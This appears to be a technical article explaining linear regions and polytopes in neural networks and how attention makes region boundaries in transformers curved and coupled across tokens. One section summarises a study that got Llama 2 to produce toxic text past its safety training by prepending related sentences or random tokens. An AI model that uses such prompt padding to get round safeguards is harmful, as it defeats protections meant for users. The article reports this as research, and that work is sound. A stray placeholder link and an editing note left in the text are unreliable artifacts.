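# Linear regions in transformers: how attention couples activation regions across token positions

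## What are linear regions, and why use them to interpret networks?

A linear region of a neural network is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine map, that is, it multiplies the input by one fixed matrix and adds one fixed vector. Networks with a common type of neuron divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many of these regions, each with flat sides. Since about 2014, theorists have counted the regions to measure how complicated a function a network can compute. Later, a group of interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations a trained network has learned, proposed describing networks in terms of these regions. The proposal in its simple form does not fit transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because their attention operation multiplies quantities computed from different parts of a text, and a product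 of two varying quantities is not affine.

The pieces come from the neurons. Each neuron in a layer takes the layer's input vector $x$, computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$ with learned weights $w$ and a learned bias $b$, and then applies an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function $\max(0,a)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on (its output equals the weighted sum) or off (its output is zero), and it switches where $w\cdot x+b=0$. The inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The weights set the hyperplane's tilt, and the bias shifts it.

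### Three neurons, seven polytopes

Take a layer with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2),\qquad h_3=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2).$$

The first neuron switches between on and off at the vertical axis of the plane, the second at the horizontal axis, and the third at a slanted line through (2, 0) and (0, 2). The spline code of an input is a string with one digit per neuron, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. All inputs with the same code make up one polytope, a region with flat faces.

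| Spline code | Where the polytope lies | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | the triangle between the two axes and the slanted line | $(x_1,\ x_2,\ 0)$ |
| 111 | the rest of the upper right quadrant, beyond the slanted line | $(x_1,\ x_2,\ x_1+x_2-2)$ |
| 100 | the lower right quadrant, on the near side of the slanted line | $(x_1,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| 101 | the lower right quadrant, beyond the slanted line | $(x_1,\ 0,\ x_1+x_2-2)$ |
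| 010 | the upper left quadrant, on the near side of the slanted line | $(0,\ x_2,\ 0)$ |
| 011 | the upper left quadrant, beyond the slanted line | $(0,\ x_2,\ x_1+x_2-2)$ |
| 000 | the lower left quadrant | $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |

Three digits allow eight codes, but 001 never occurs because it would need two numbers that are not positive and yet add up to more than 2. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) works through a layer of the same size with less tidy weights, which also has seven regions, but its impossible code is 000. In the table, every region except the triangle extends to infinity. Geometers would call only the triangle a "polytope" and the rest polyhedra, but the interpretability literature calls them all polytopes.

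Within each polytope the layer is a matrix and an offset. For codes 111 and 110 they are

$$h=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand map is the left-hand one with the third neuron's row and offset set to zero. The two maps agree on the slanted line because $x_1+x_2-2$ is zero there, so the output has no jump. In general, if $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $b$ its bias vector and $D$ the diagonal matrix with the spline code on its diagonal, the layer computes $DWx+Db$ everywhere in the polytope with that code.

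Seven is the most that three lines can do. One line cuts the plane into two parts, and another line that crosses it makes four. A new line that crosses both of these at different points falls into three stretches, and each stretch splits one existing part in two, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. Lines placed like this, with no two parallel and no three through one point, are in general position. For $m$ hyperplanes in general position in $n$ dimensions the number of parts is

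$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i},$$

a result of the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky from 1975 that Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, apply to networks with one hidden layer. With $m=3$ and $n=2$ the sum is 1 + 3 + 3. When there are at least as many dimensions as hyperplanes, the sum equals $2^m$ and every code occurs.

### What depth does to the boundaries

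Now we add a second-layer neuron that takes the three first-layer outputs as inputs and has the weighted sum $p=h_1+2h_2-1$. Its boundary is where $p=0$. In the triangle 110, the first-layer outputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the boundary is the line $x_1+2x_2=1$, which runs from (1, 0) to (0, ½). Below the horizontal axis, $h_2$ is zero, so the boundary is $x_1=1$ and runs straight down. Left of the vertical axis, $h_1$ is zero, so the boundary is $x_2=½$ and runs level to the left. The neuron therefore produces one continuous line with two bends, both where it crosses a first-layer boundary.

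Inside one first-layer polytope, the second layer's input is an affine function of $x$, so the second layer's boundaries are straight there. The next polytope has a different affine function, so the boundaries have a different slope. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, at any depth and for all but a negligible set of weights, a neuron's boundary coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. In the example, the bent line cuts three of the seven polytopes in two, making ten regions in total. It cannot enter polytope 000 because every first-layer output is zero there, so the second layer receives the same input from the whole quadrant.

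Polytopes and linear regions are not quite the same thing, and the example shows how they come apart. Suppose the network's only output is $\max(0,p)$. Four of the ten polytopes lie on the off side of the bent line, where the output is zero throughout, so they merge into one linear region. On the on side, the state of the third neuron makes no difference because $p$ gives $h_3$ no weight, and six polytopes merge into three regions. Ten polytopes, four linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick show that [polytopes, which they call activation regions, are always convex](https://example.invalid)

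, while linear regions need not be. (Correction: the link in the sentence before this is a stray placeholder I typed by mistake, not a source; delete it and keep the words.)

Hanin and Rolnick also show that the two counts are close for typical weights, and many papers treat the terms as synonyms. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions in use. One of their example networks, with six hidden neurons, has between three and seven regions depending on the definition. They also prove that exact counting is intractable under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds.

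The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. Montúfar and colleagues explain this by folding. A layer can map several separate parts of its input space onto the same outputs, like folding a sheet of paper, so a boundary that a later layer draws through those outputs appears in every one of those parts. In an example from Huchette and colleagues, four ReLU neurons produce a zigzag with four linear pieces, each running between 0 and 1. Feeding the zigzag into a copy of itself gives sixteen pieces, and $L$ such layers give $4^L$. Three layers, with twelve neurons in all, therefore make 64 pieces, whereas a single layer of twelve neurons can cut a line into at most 13.

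Those weights are hand-picked, though, and trained networks differ. Hanin and Rolnick show that for random weights, under reasonable assumptions on gradients and biases, the average number of polytopes grows at most like $N^n/n!$ for $N$ neurons and $n$ inputs, whatever the depth. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted polytopes in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count began near $N^2/2$, which is 1,800 for three layers of twenty neurons, and changed little during training. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) extends region counts to a simplified transformer.

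### Regions and directions

Most interpretability work describes a network's internal states in terms of directions in activation space. On this view, a feature such as "this text is about cooking" corresponds to a direction, and the activation vector's length along that direction gives the feature's strength. The approach is appealing because a direction means the same thing everywhere, so a researcher can study it once.

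In a network with ReLU neurons, scaling an input can change the direction of the output. In the example layer, the point (0.5, 0.25) lies in the triangle and produces the output (0.5, 0.25, 0). Multiplying the point by four keeps its direction but moves it beyond the slanted line to (2, 1), where the output is (2, 1, 1), which points in a different direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in an image classifier, where scaling up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. A description by directions therefore also needs the range within which each direction keeps its meaning, which the directions alone do not give.

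Black and colleagues propose the polytope lens, which describes a network by its polytopes, or by groups of neighbouring ones. *Mad Max* (2018), by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, laid the groundwork by treating networks as splines, functions pieced together from simple local maps. Within one polytope, the whole network, including its nonlinearities, acts as a single matrix and offset, so a step in a given direction changes the output in the same way anywhere inside it. Two polytopes that share a face usually differ in the state of one neuron, so their maps should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues infer that a network can treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby polytopes, and they suggest that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes.

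This is a hypothesis about meaning, and the geometry alone cannot establish it, since a network with random weights has polytopes too. The 2022 experiments, on an image classifier and GPT-2 models, gave it partial support. There are also far too many polytopes to examine one by one, and a list of them does not break a network's state into parts that a researcher can understand separately, as directions can. If networks mostly use directions that stay valid across many polytopes, analyzing the polytopes adds little. Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits justify these difficulties.

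Researchers still use the broader idea of describing activations by region. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted thousands of Gaussian clusters, each with its own few directions of variation, to the activations of two language models. In most settings, moving activations towards a cluster's centre steered the models' output better than a standard method based on global directions. These regions are defined by where the data lie rather than by which neurons are on, so the result supports local description in general more than it supports polytopes.

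Black and colleagues describe their geometry for networks without attention. One question they leave open is how to describe polytopes in a transformer, where attention "makes activations (and hence polytopes) interact multiplicatively across sequence positions".

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes the rest of the model as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back to the stream. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one number for every possible next token.

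The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer is a small network of the kind described above, typically with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If its activation function is ReLU, its neurons divide the space of residual vectors into polytopes. The model adds the layer's output to the stream instead of replacing the stream, so vectors that switch every neuron off still differ from one another when they reach the next layer, unlike the inputs in polytope 000. The model applies the same MLP weights separately at each position. As *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes, how a piecewise linear layer of this sort changes the vector at a position depends only on that vector's own values.

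Most models also normalise a vector before an attention or MLP layer uses it. The classic method, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The divisor depends on the vector, so this step is not affine either.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn the residual vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each position draws from each other position, and values are the content that moves. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani and colleagues:

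$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices with one row per position, holding the queries, keys and values, and $K^T$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped. The entry of $QK^T$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the attention score, the dot product of position $i$'s query with position $j$'s key. The number of entries in a key vector is $d_k$, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large when keys have many entries. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, which gives positive weights that sum to 1 in each row. These weights are the attention pattern, and multiplying them by $V$ gives each position a weighted average of the values.

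Suppose an attention head at one position computes scores of 2 and 0 for two positions, and $d_k=4$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}=2$ gives scaled scores of 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The head returns 0.73 times the first position's value vector plus 0.27 times the second's.

A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so a causal mask sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Each head then multiplies its weighted average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The multiplication in the 2022 question starts with the scores, because each score is a product of two vectors that come from different tokens, unless a position attends to itself.

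## Why does attention make regions depend on several tokens at once?

An MLP neuron applies the same weights whatever the text, so its boundary stays where training left it. An attention head scores each position with weights that come from another position, and those change with every text. Let $x_i$ be the residual vector at position $i$. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the head's query and key matrices, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

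$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^T(W_Kx_j)=x_i^T\,W\,x_j,\qquad W=W_Q^TW_K.$$

Elhage and colleagues merge the two matrices in this way because the scores depend only on their combination. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either vector while the other stays fixed. Doubling one vector doubles the score, and doubling both quadruples it.

### When one position outscores another

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so position $i$ gives more weight to $j$ than to $l$ exactly when

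$$x_i^T\,W\,(x_j-x_l)>0.$$

(Dividing both scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ does not change the sign.) Let $i$, $j$ and $l$ be three different positions. If $x_j$ and $x_l$ are fixed, $W(x_j-x_l)$ is a fixed vector that acts like a neuron's weights, so the boundary is a hyperplane in the space of $x_i$. The boundary is also a hyperplane in the space of $x_j$ or $x_l$ when the other two vectors are fixed. When all three vary, every term multiplies an entry of $x_i$ by an entry of $x_j$ or $x_l$, so the boundary is a quadratic surface in the joint input space, where the vectors at all positions vary together. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, which counts flat-sided cells for fixed keys, notes that the comparisons become coupled and generally quadratic when the keys vary too.

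A small example shows the effect on a single token. The vectors have two entries, $W$ is the identity matrix, $x_j=(1,0)$, and $x_l=(0,1)$. Position $j$ scores higher than $l$ wherever the first entry of $x_i$ is larger than the second, so the boundary is the diagonal. At $x_i=(1,\,1.5)$, the scores are 1 for $j$ and 1.5 for $l$, so $l$ scores higher. If a different token at position $j$ has $x_j=(2,0)$, the scores become 2 and 1.5, and $j$ scores higher. The boundary has moved, so $x_i$ is now on the other side of it even though $x_i$ has not changed.

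The inequality is still quadratic in real heads, which can include biases and rotary position embeddings. A bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it cancels out of the comparison. A bias on the queries adds a term that is linear in $x_j-x_l$. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, make the combined matrix depend on the token positions, so $j$ and $l$ each get their own version of $W$.

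This quadratic surface curves in relatively few directions. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head's queries and keys have roughly a tenth to a hundredth as many entries as the residual vector. With 640 entries in the residual vector and 64 in the key, three tokens have 1,920 coordinates between them, but the comparison depends only on the 64 numbers in $W_Qx_i$ and the 64 in $W_K(x_j-x_l)$. The surface therefore curves only within those 128 directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits this shared space of queries and keys into smaller components that people can interpret. Scores are high when features of the query and the key align within one of these components.

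The inequality is linear in the products of entries, which together form a matrix, the outer product of $x_i$ and $x_j-x_l$. The boundary is therefore flat again in the space of all matrices of that size, where it is a hyperplane. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, use this form to study training, where the tokens are given and $W$ changes. They prove that under suitable conditions gradient descent drives $W$ towards the direction that separates the most useful token in each sequence from the rest by the widest margin. The form is less helpful for studying the geometry of inputs, because outer products fill only a thin, curved part of the matrix space. For vectors with two entries, they are the 2-by-2 matrices with determinant zero, a curved three-dimensional set in four dimensions.

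Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, observed this coupling in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers removed a feature representing the name of an aunt or uncle from the vector at "Sally", but only in the score computation of a small share of the heads. The model then offered generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Their method writes each score as a sum of products, one for each pair of a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position. The effect of a feature at "Sally" on attention therefore depends on which features are present at the later "Aunt".

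### A position that attends to itself

Everything so far assumed three different positions. A causal mask hides only later tokens, so each position also scores itself, and the comparison with an earlier position $l$ becomes

$$x_i^T\,W\,(x_i-x_l)>0.$$

Now $x_i$ appears twice, so the boundary can curve even if every other token is fixed. With $W$ the identity and $x_l=(2,0)$, the condition holds exactly when $x_i$ lies outside the circle with centre (1, 0) and radius 1. At (1, 0), inside the circle, the position's score with itself is 1 and its score with $l$ is 2. At (3, 0), outside it, the scores are 9 and 6. Other matrices give ellipses, hyperbolas or, in special cases, straight lines.

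Fixed-context analysis varies one position's vector while holding the keys and values of the other positions constant. The boundary where two other positions have equal attention scores is then flat, but the boundary where one of them ties with the varying position remains quadratic unless the analyst also fixes the varying position's key.

### A gate between two tokens

The simplest example of the joint geometry has two tokens with one number each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a gate that opens when their product passes 1:

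$$g(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1x_2-1).$$

The gate $\max(0,\,x_1x_2-1)$ is a ReLU applied to an attention score, with $W=1$ and an offset of −1. The first token's value $x_1$ acts as the weight on the second token's value $x_2$, so changing $x_1$ changes which values of $x_2$ open the gate. When $x_1=2$, the gate is the ordinary neuron $\max(0,\,2x_2-1)$, which opens for $x_2$ above 0.5. When $x_1=4$, it is $\max(0,\,4x_2-1)$ and opens for $x_2$ above 0.25. When $x_1=0$, it never opens, and when $x_1=-2$, it opens for $x_2$ below −0.5.

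In the plane of both tokens, the boundary $x_1x_2=1$ is a hyperbola with one branch in the upper right quadrant and one in the lower left. The gate is on beyond each branch and off between them. The off region is not convex, because the gate is off at (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 2), where the product is 0.8, but on at their midpoint (1.2, 1.2), where the product is 1.44. In a ReLU network each spline code corresponds to one convex polytope, but here the code 1 corresponds to two separate pieces of the plane.

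Besides having a curved boundary, the gate has no linear regions on its on side, because its output there is $x_1x_2-1$, which is not affine on any patch of the plane. Yet with either token held fixed, the gate is an ordinary ReLU function of the other, with at most one kink. An analyst who varied one token at a time would therefore see only piecewise linear functions, with a different one for each value of the fixed token.

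### Shifting a boundary and bending it

It would be wrong to blame all this on the mere fact that attention moves information between positions. Suppose position 2 receives half of $x_1$, always half, and adds it to its own residual stream. A later neuron at position 2 with a threshold of 1 is on when

$$x_2+0.5\,x_1>1.$$

The neuron's boundary in $x_2$ now depends on the other token, $x_1$. It lies at $x_2=1$ when $x_1=0$, at $x_2=0.5$ when $x_1=1$, and at $x_2=0$ when $x_1=2$. The boundary is still a straight line in the joint $(x_1, x_2)$ plane.

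The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let $a_{ij}$ be constant attention weights and $M$ the matrix that turns a residual vector into the head's contribution (the value matrix followed by the output matrix). A neuron at position $i$ with weights $w$ and bias $b$ then has the weighted sum

$$w\cdot\Big(x_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,M\,x_j\Big)+b,$$

which is affine in all the token vectors together. Its boundary is a flat hyperplane in the joint input space. Seen from position $i$ alone, the other tokens shift the hyperplane but never change its tilt. This is additive coupling, and ReLU networks have plenty of it. A convolutional image classifier like the one that Black and colleagues studied combines neighbouring positions with fixed weights, and the polytope description covers it without changes.

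In a model with MLP layers and no attention, each position has its own polytopes, and the regions of the joint space are all the combinations of one polytope per position. With two one-dimensional tokens, these regions are rectangles. Additive coupling introduces slanted boundaries that depend on both tokens, so separate lists of polytopes for each position no longer describe the joint regions, although the regions still have flat sides.

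Now let the weight depend on the input. Under ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax on the scores with a ReLU, position 2 multiplies the value $x_1$ by the weight $\max(0,\,x_1x_2)$. Leaving out its attention to itself, the neuron is on when

$$x_2+\max(0,\,x_1x_2)\,x_1>1.$$

For negative $x_1$ the boundary is the straight line $x_2=1$, because the attention weight there is zero. For positive $x_1$ it is the curve $x_2=1/(1+x_1^2)$, which falls to 0.5 at $x_1=1$, 0.2 at $x_1=2$ and 0.1 at $x_1=3$. The context also changes how strongly the neuron responds to $x_2$. Each unit of $x_2$ adds 10 to the left-hand side when $x_1=3$, compared with 1 when $x_1=0$. This coupling is multiplicative because the head multiplies a quadratic score by a value, which produces the degree-three term $x_1^2x_2$. Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) prove more generally, in *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline*, that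 a ReLU attention layer is a cubic spline, a continuous function pieced together from polynomials of degree at most three.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction in its work on certifying that small input changes cannot alter a model's answer. It separates "cross-position dependency", where an output depends on the inputs at all positions, from "cross-nonlinearity", where a model multiplies or divides two quantities that both vary. Tracking the dependency took a lot of computation, but the products and quotients needed new bounds because feed-forward networks don't contain such operations.

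### Products, softmax and norms

Besides the products between tokens, softmax and layer normalisation also prevent a transformer from being piecewise linear. Softmax is smooth, so its output bends gradually instead of at sharp boundaries. Even with all keys and values fixed, that output is generally not affine on any open set of queries. The division in layer normalisation is not affine either, though it involves only one token. Black and colleagues listed smooth functions such as softmax and the products across positions as separate open questions, but discussions of transformers often treat all three obstacles as one.

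The distinction is useful because each common simplification removes a different selection of obstacles:

| Simplification | Products between tokens | Smoothness of softmax | Division by a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the attention patterns | gone | gone | stays |
| Freeze the patterns and the norms | gone | gone | gone |
| Fix all keys and values | gone | stays | stays |
| Hard attention | stays, in the comparisons | gone | stays |
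| ReLU attention | stays | gone | stays |
| Sparsemax, and layer normalisation without the division | stays | gone | gone |

Freezing attention means running the model once, recording the attention patterns and then treating them as constants. When Elhage and colleagues do this in small models that have only attention layers and no normalisation, the output becomes a linear function of the tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also freeze the norms and replace the MLP layers with more interpretable parts, so that the direct interactions between features are linear for a given prompt. However, the method cannot explain why a head attended where it did. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" appears to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through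 the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

Hard attention copies the value of the highest-scoring position. As long as the same position scores highest, the head's output is a fixed matrix times that position's vector. In a single layer without normalisation, the joint input space therefore has linear regions in the strict sense, each with one affine map, but their boundaries are the quadratic surfaces derived above. The output also usually jumps where the highest-scoring position changes, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* needs three simplifications to get flat-sided regions: hard attention, fixed keys and no normalisation.

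The last row of the table comes closest to testing how much the products matter by themselves. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) replaced softmax with sparsemax and dropped the division from layer normalisation. Sparsemax is a piecewise linear function that also turns scores into weights that sum to 1. For the scaled scores of 1 and 0 in the earlier softmax example, it gives weights of exactly 1 and 0. The dot products between queries and keys remained, so the network was still not piecewise linear. Liao and colleagues therefore had to check it with a solver for quadratic constraints instead of the existing tools for ReLU networks, which combine linear constraints with on/off variables.

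Many recent transformers have gated MLP layers, which add a product not listed in the table. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes these layers as multiplying two different projections of the same input vector entry by entry. If one projection passes through a ReLU, the layer's boundaries are flat, but the function between them is quadratic. Both factors come from the same position, so freezing the attention patterns or fixing the context doesn't remove the product.

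### What curved regions cost

The flat-sided regions of a ReLU network are convex, so if two inputs share a spline code, every point between them shares it too, and so does the average of any number of inputs with that code. A researcher can therefore average the activations for similar texts that share a code and know that the average lies in the same polytope. The hyperbola breaks this guarantee, because the gate can be off at two points and on at their average. The off region is still convex in each token separately, because for any fixed $x_1$, the values of $x_2$ that leave the gate off form a half-line or the whole line.

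Linear programming no longer works either. Within a polytope, finding the largest value an output can take means maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, which standard software does quickly even with thousands of variables. Exact verification of a whole ReLU network is still NP-hard, as Shi and colleagues point out, but that difficulty comes from the number of polytopes, each of which is easy to handle. With quadratic inequalities, a single region can be hard. Suppose both tokens are at 3, so the gate is on, and we want the smallest change that closes it. Reducing both tokens equally leads to (1, 1), at a distance of about 2.83. Changing mostly one token leads to (2.62, 0.38) or (0.38, 2.62), which are closer, at about 2.65. A convex region always has a single nearest point, but this region has two. If the starting point moves slightly off the diagonal, one of them becomes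 a local minimum, closer than all its neighbours but farther than the other point, and a search that only makes small improvements can get stuck there.

The third property lost is a finite list of flat faces. A few weights and a bias describe each face of a polytope completely, but no finite set of straight lines traces a hyperbola exactly. A single line may be accurate enough near a given point. The tangent at (2, 0.5) puts the boundary for $x_1=2.2$ at 0.45, and the true value is about 0.455. For $x_1=4$ it gives 0 instead of 0.25. The accuracy of the flat approximation therefore depends on how far the other tokens' vectors move, and replacing one word with another moves its vector in a jump rather than gradually.

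A finite description is still possible if the faces can be curved. Lai and colleagues use semialgebraic partitions, which group inputs by whether each polynomial in a finite list is positive, negative or zero. Polytopes are the special case in which all the polynomials have degree one. For the gate, the only polynomial is $x_1x_2-1$. Semialgebraic partitions work for ReLU attention, and Lai and colleagues show that they still work with residual connections, but layer normalisation does not fit their framework. Ordinary softmax does not fit either, because the boundary equation of a neuron after it generally contains exponentials of the scores.

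## What stays piecewise linear if attention is frozen or set aside?

Researchers can get flat-sided regions in a transformer either by studying an MLP layer by itself, with attention's output as its input, or by holding the attention patterns fixed, which makes attention a linear layer. Both approaches give exact results, but about something narrower than the whole transformer.

### The MLP layer on its own

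An MLP layer with ReLU neurons divides its input space into polytopes. The layer applies the same weights at every token position, so the polytopes are the same for all positions. A 100-token prompt corresponds to 100 points in this space, usually in different polytopes.

However, the MLP layer's input has already been through attention. In the earlier example with ReLU attention, a neuron at position 2 was on when $u>1$, with $u=x_2+\max(0,x_1x_2)\,x_1$. In the MLP's input space, the boundary is the point $u=1$ for every text. In terms of the two tokens, the same boundary includes the curve $x_2=1/(1+x_1^2)$. The MLP layer's polytopes are therefore exact, but we can't tell from them which texts lead to which polytope.

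*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) applied this analysis to Llama 2 and Mistral. The MLP layers of these models have no biases, so every boundary passes through the origin and every polytope is a cone. Multiplying a vector by a positive number keeps it in the same cone, so the division in the normalisation step before the MLP does not change the spline code. The residual connection doesn't change it either, because it only adds the old vector to the layer's output. These models use smooth gates instead of ReLUs, so the cones only mark where each gate's weighted sum changes sign. The paper treats the function inside a cone as affine, but the layer multiplies each gate by a second linear function of the same vector, and the product is roughly quadratic where the gate's weighted sum is large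 and positive.

### Where attention can send a vector

Balestriero and colleagues also asked which vectors attention can pass to the MLP. Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors and lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them all. For two value vectors the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. With the weights of 0.73 and 0.27 from the earlier softmax example, the output lies 27% of the way from the first value vector to the second.

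The layer then multiplies each head's output by that head's output matrix and adds the results. The Minkowski sum of several sets is the set of all sums that take one point from each. Suppose one head can produce any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and another any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The Minkowski sum of these segments is the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 1).

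The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues prove puts this in general form. Let $\mathbb{H}_h(i)$ be the convex hull of the value vectors that head $h$ can use at position $i$, after multiplication by the output matrix. With $H$ heads, the attention layer's output at position $i$ lies in

$$\mathbb{H}_1(i)+\mathbb{H}_2(i)+\dots+\mathbb{H}_H(i),$$

and the dimension of this set is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\#\{\,j\le i:\ A^h_{ij}>0\,\},$$

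where $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$. In words, we count the positions that receive some attention in each head and add up the counts.

The bound is loose. In the parallelogram example it gives 2 + 2 = 4, but a parallelogram has two dimensions. Softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero to an unmasked position, so the count is just the number of tokens so far times the number of heads. In Llama 2 7B, a value vector has 128 entries, so no head's hull can have more than 128 dimensions, and the bound adds no information after 128 tokens.

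The dimension matters because it limits how many polytopes the attention output can reach. By the formula for hyperplanes in general position, 20 hyperplanes cut a line into at most 21 parts, a plane into 211, and three-dimensional space into 1,351. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the number of MLP regions within reach grows exponentially with the dimension of the attention output. This is an upper limit, and the growth must slow as the dimension approaches the number of neurons. They suggest that this growth helps explain why longer prompts with worked reasoning improve answers, although they call having more regions necessary but not sufficient for the improvement.

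### Using the geometry to detect toxic text

In their experiments, Balestriero and colleagues counted only the weights above a tenth of the largest one, instead of all positive weights, and called this count the intrinsic dimension. It is a reasonable measure of how many tokens matter to a head, but it differs from the dimension in the theorem, because a token with 1% of the attention can still move the output in a direction of its own.

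In one experiment, the researchers tried to make Llama 2 produce toxic text despite its safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each prompt ended with a toxic sentence from the ToxiGen dataset. When harmless sentences on a related topic came first, the intrinsic dimension rose and the model's answers became toxic. Unrelated sentences left the dimension about the same, and the answers stayed safe. In a larger test, the researchers put random tokens in front of 280 prompts, whose intrinsic dimension initially averaged 140. They used another model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, to judge the answers. The more the intrinsic dimension rose, the more often the answer was toxic.

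The proposed explanation is that RLHF covers only a small part of the space and that a higher dimension leads the model outside it. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Related sentences also change the prompt's topic. Random tokens avoid that problem, but they could disrupt safety training in ways unrelated to dimension.

In a separate experiment, Balestriero and colleagues used the MLP polytopes to detect toxic text. They computed seven numbers from each layer. Four are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, over the tokens, of the share of neurons that are on. The other three are the minimum, mean and standard deviation of each token's distance to the nearest polytope boundary. For a neuron with weights $w$ and no bias, the distance from a vector $u$ to its boundary is $|w\cdot u|/\lVert w\rVert$. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so there are 224 numbers for each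 text.

The test data mixed ordinary text, online comments with human toxicity labels, and ordinary text with a toxic sentence inserted. The researchers scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one. A linear classifier on the 224 numbers reached 99.18%, and the same method on Mistral 7B reached 98.45%. The best of six existing toxicity detectors reached 82.08%. A random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) using only the first three layers still reached 94.68% on Llama 2 7B and took about 5 milliseconds per text.

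The comparison favors the new method, because its classifier was trained on part of the same dataset, while the existing detectors were used off the shelf. In the appendix, the linear classifier reaches a lower 89.80% in an evaluation whose non-toxic texts include harmless comments from the labelled comment data. According to the main text, the dataset behind the 99.18% figure also includes such comments, and the paper does not explain the gap. The same 224 numbers can also be used to identify which of seven sources a text came from, with average scores above 98%, so differences between sources may account for some of the method's success.

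The experiment shows that counts of active neurons and distances to boundaries carry information about a text. None of the seven numbers identifies which polytope a token is in, so the experiment does not test whether particular polytopes correspond to particular meanings. Black and colleagues examined that question more directly by clustering spline codes in GPT-2.

### Convex hulls in trained models

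*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the convex-hull idea further for DINOv2, a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens. Its Minkowski Representation Hypothesis is that activations are sums of a few convex mixtures, each between a small set of landmark points. A patch of a rabbit picture might combine a mixture that is mostly "rabbit" among animals, one that is mostly "brown" among colours, and one that is mostly "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a point or a bounded region, rather than the usual direction in which an activation can move without limit.

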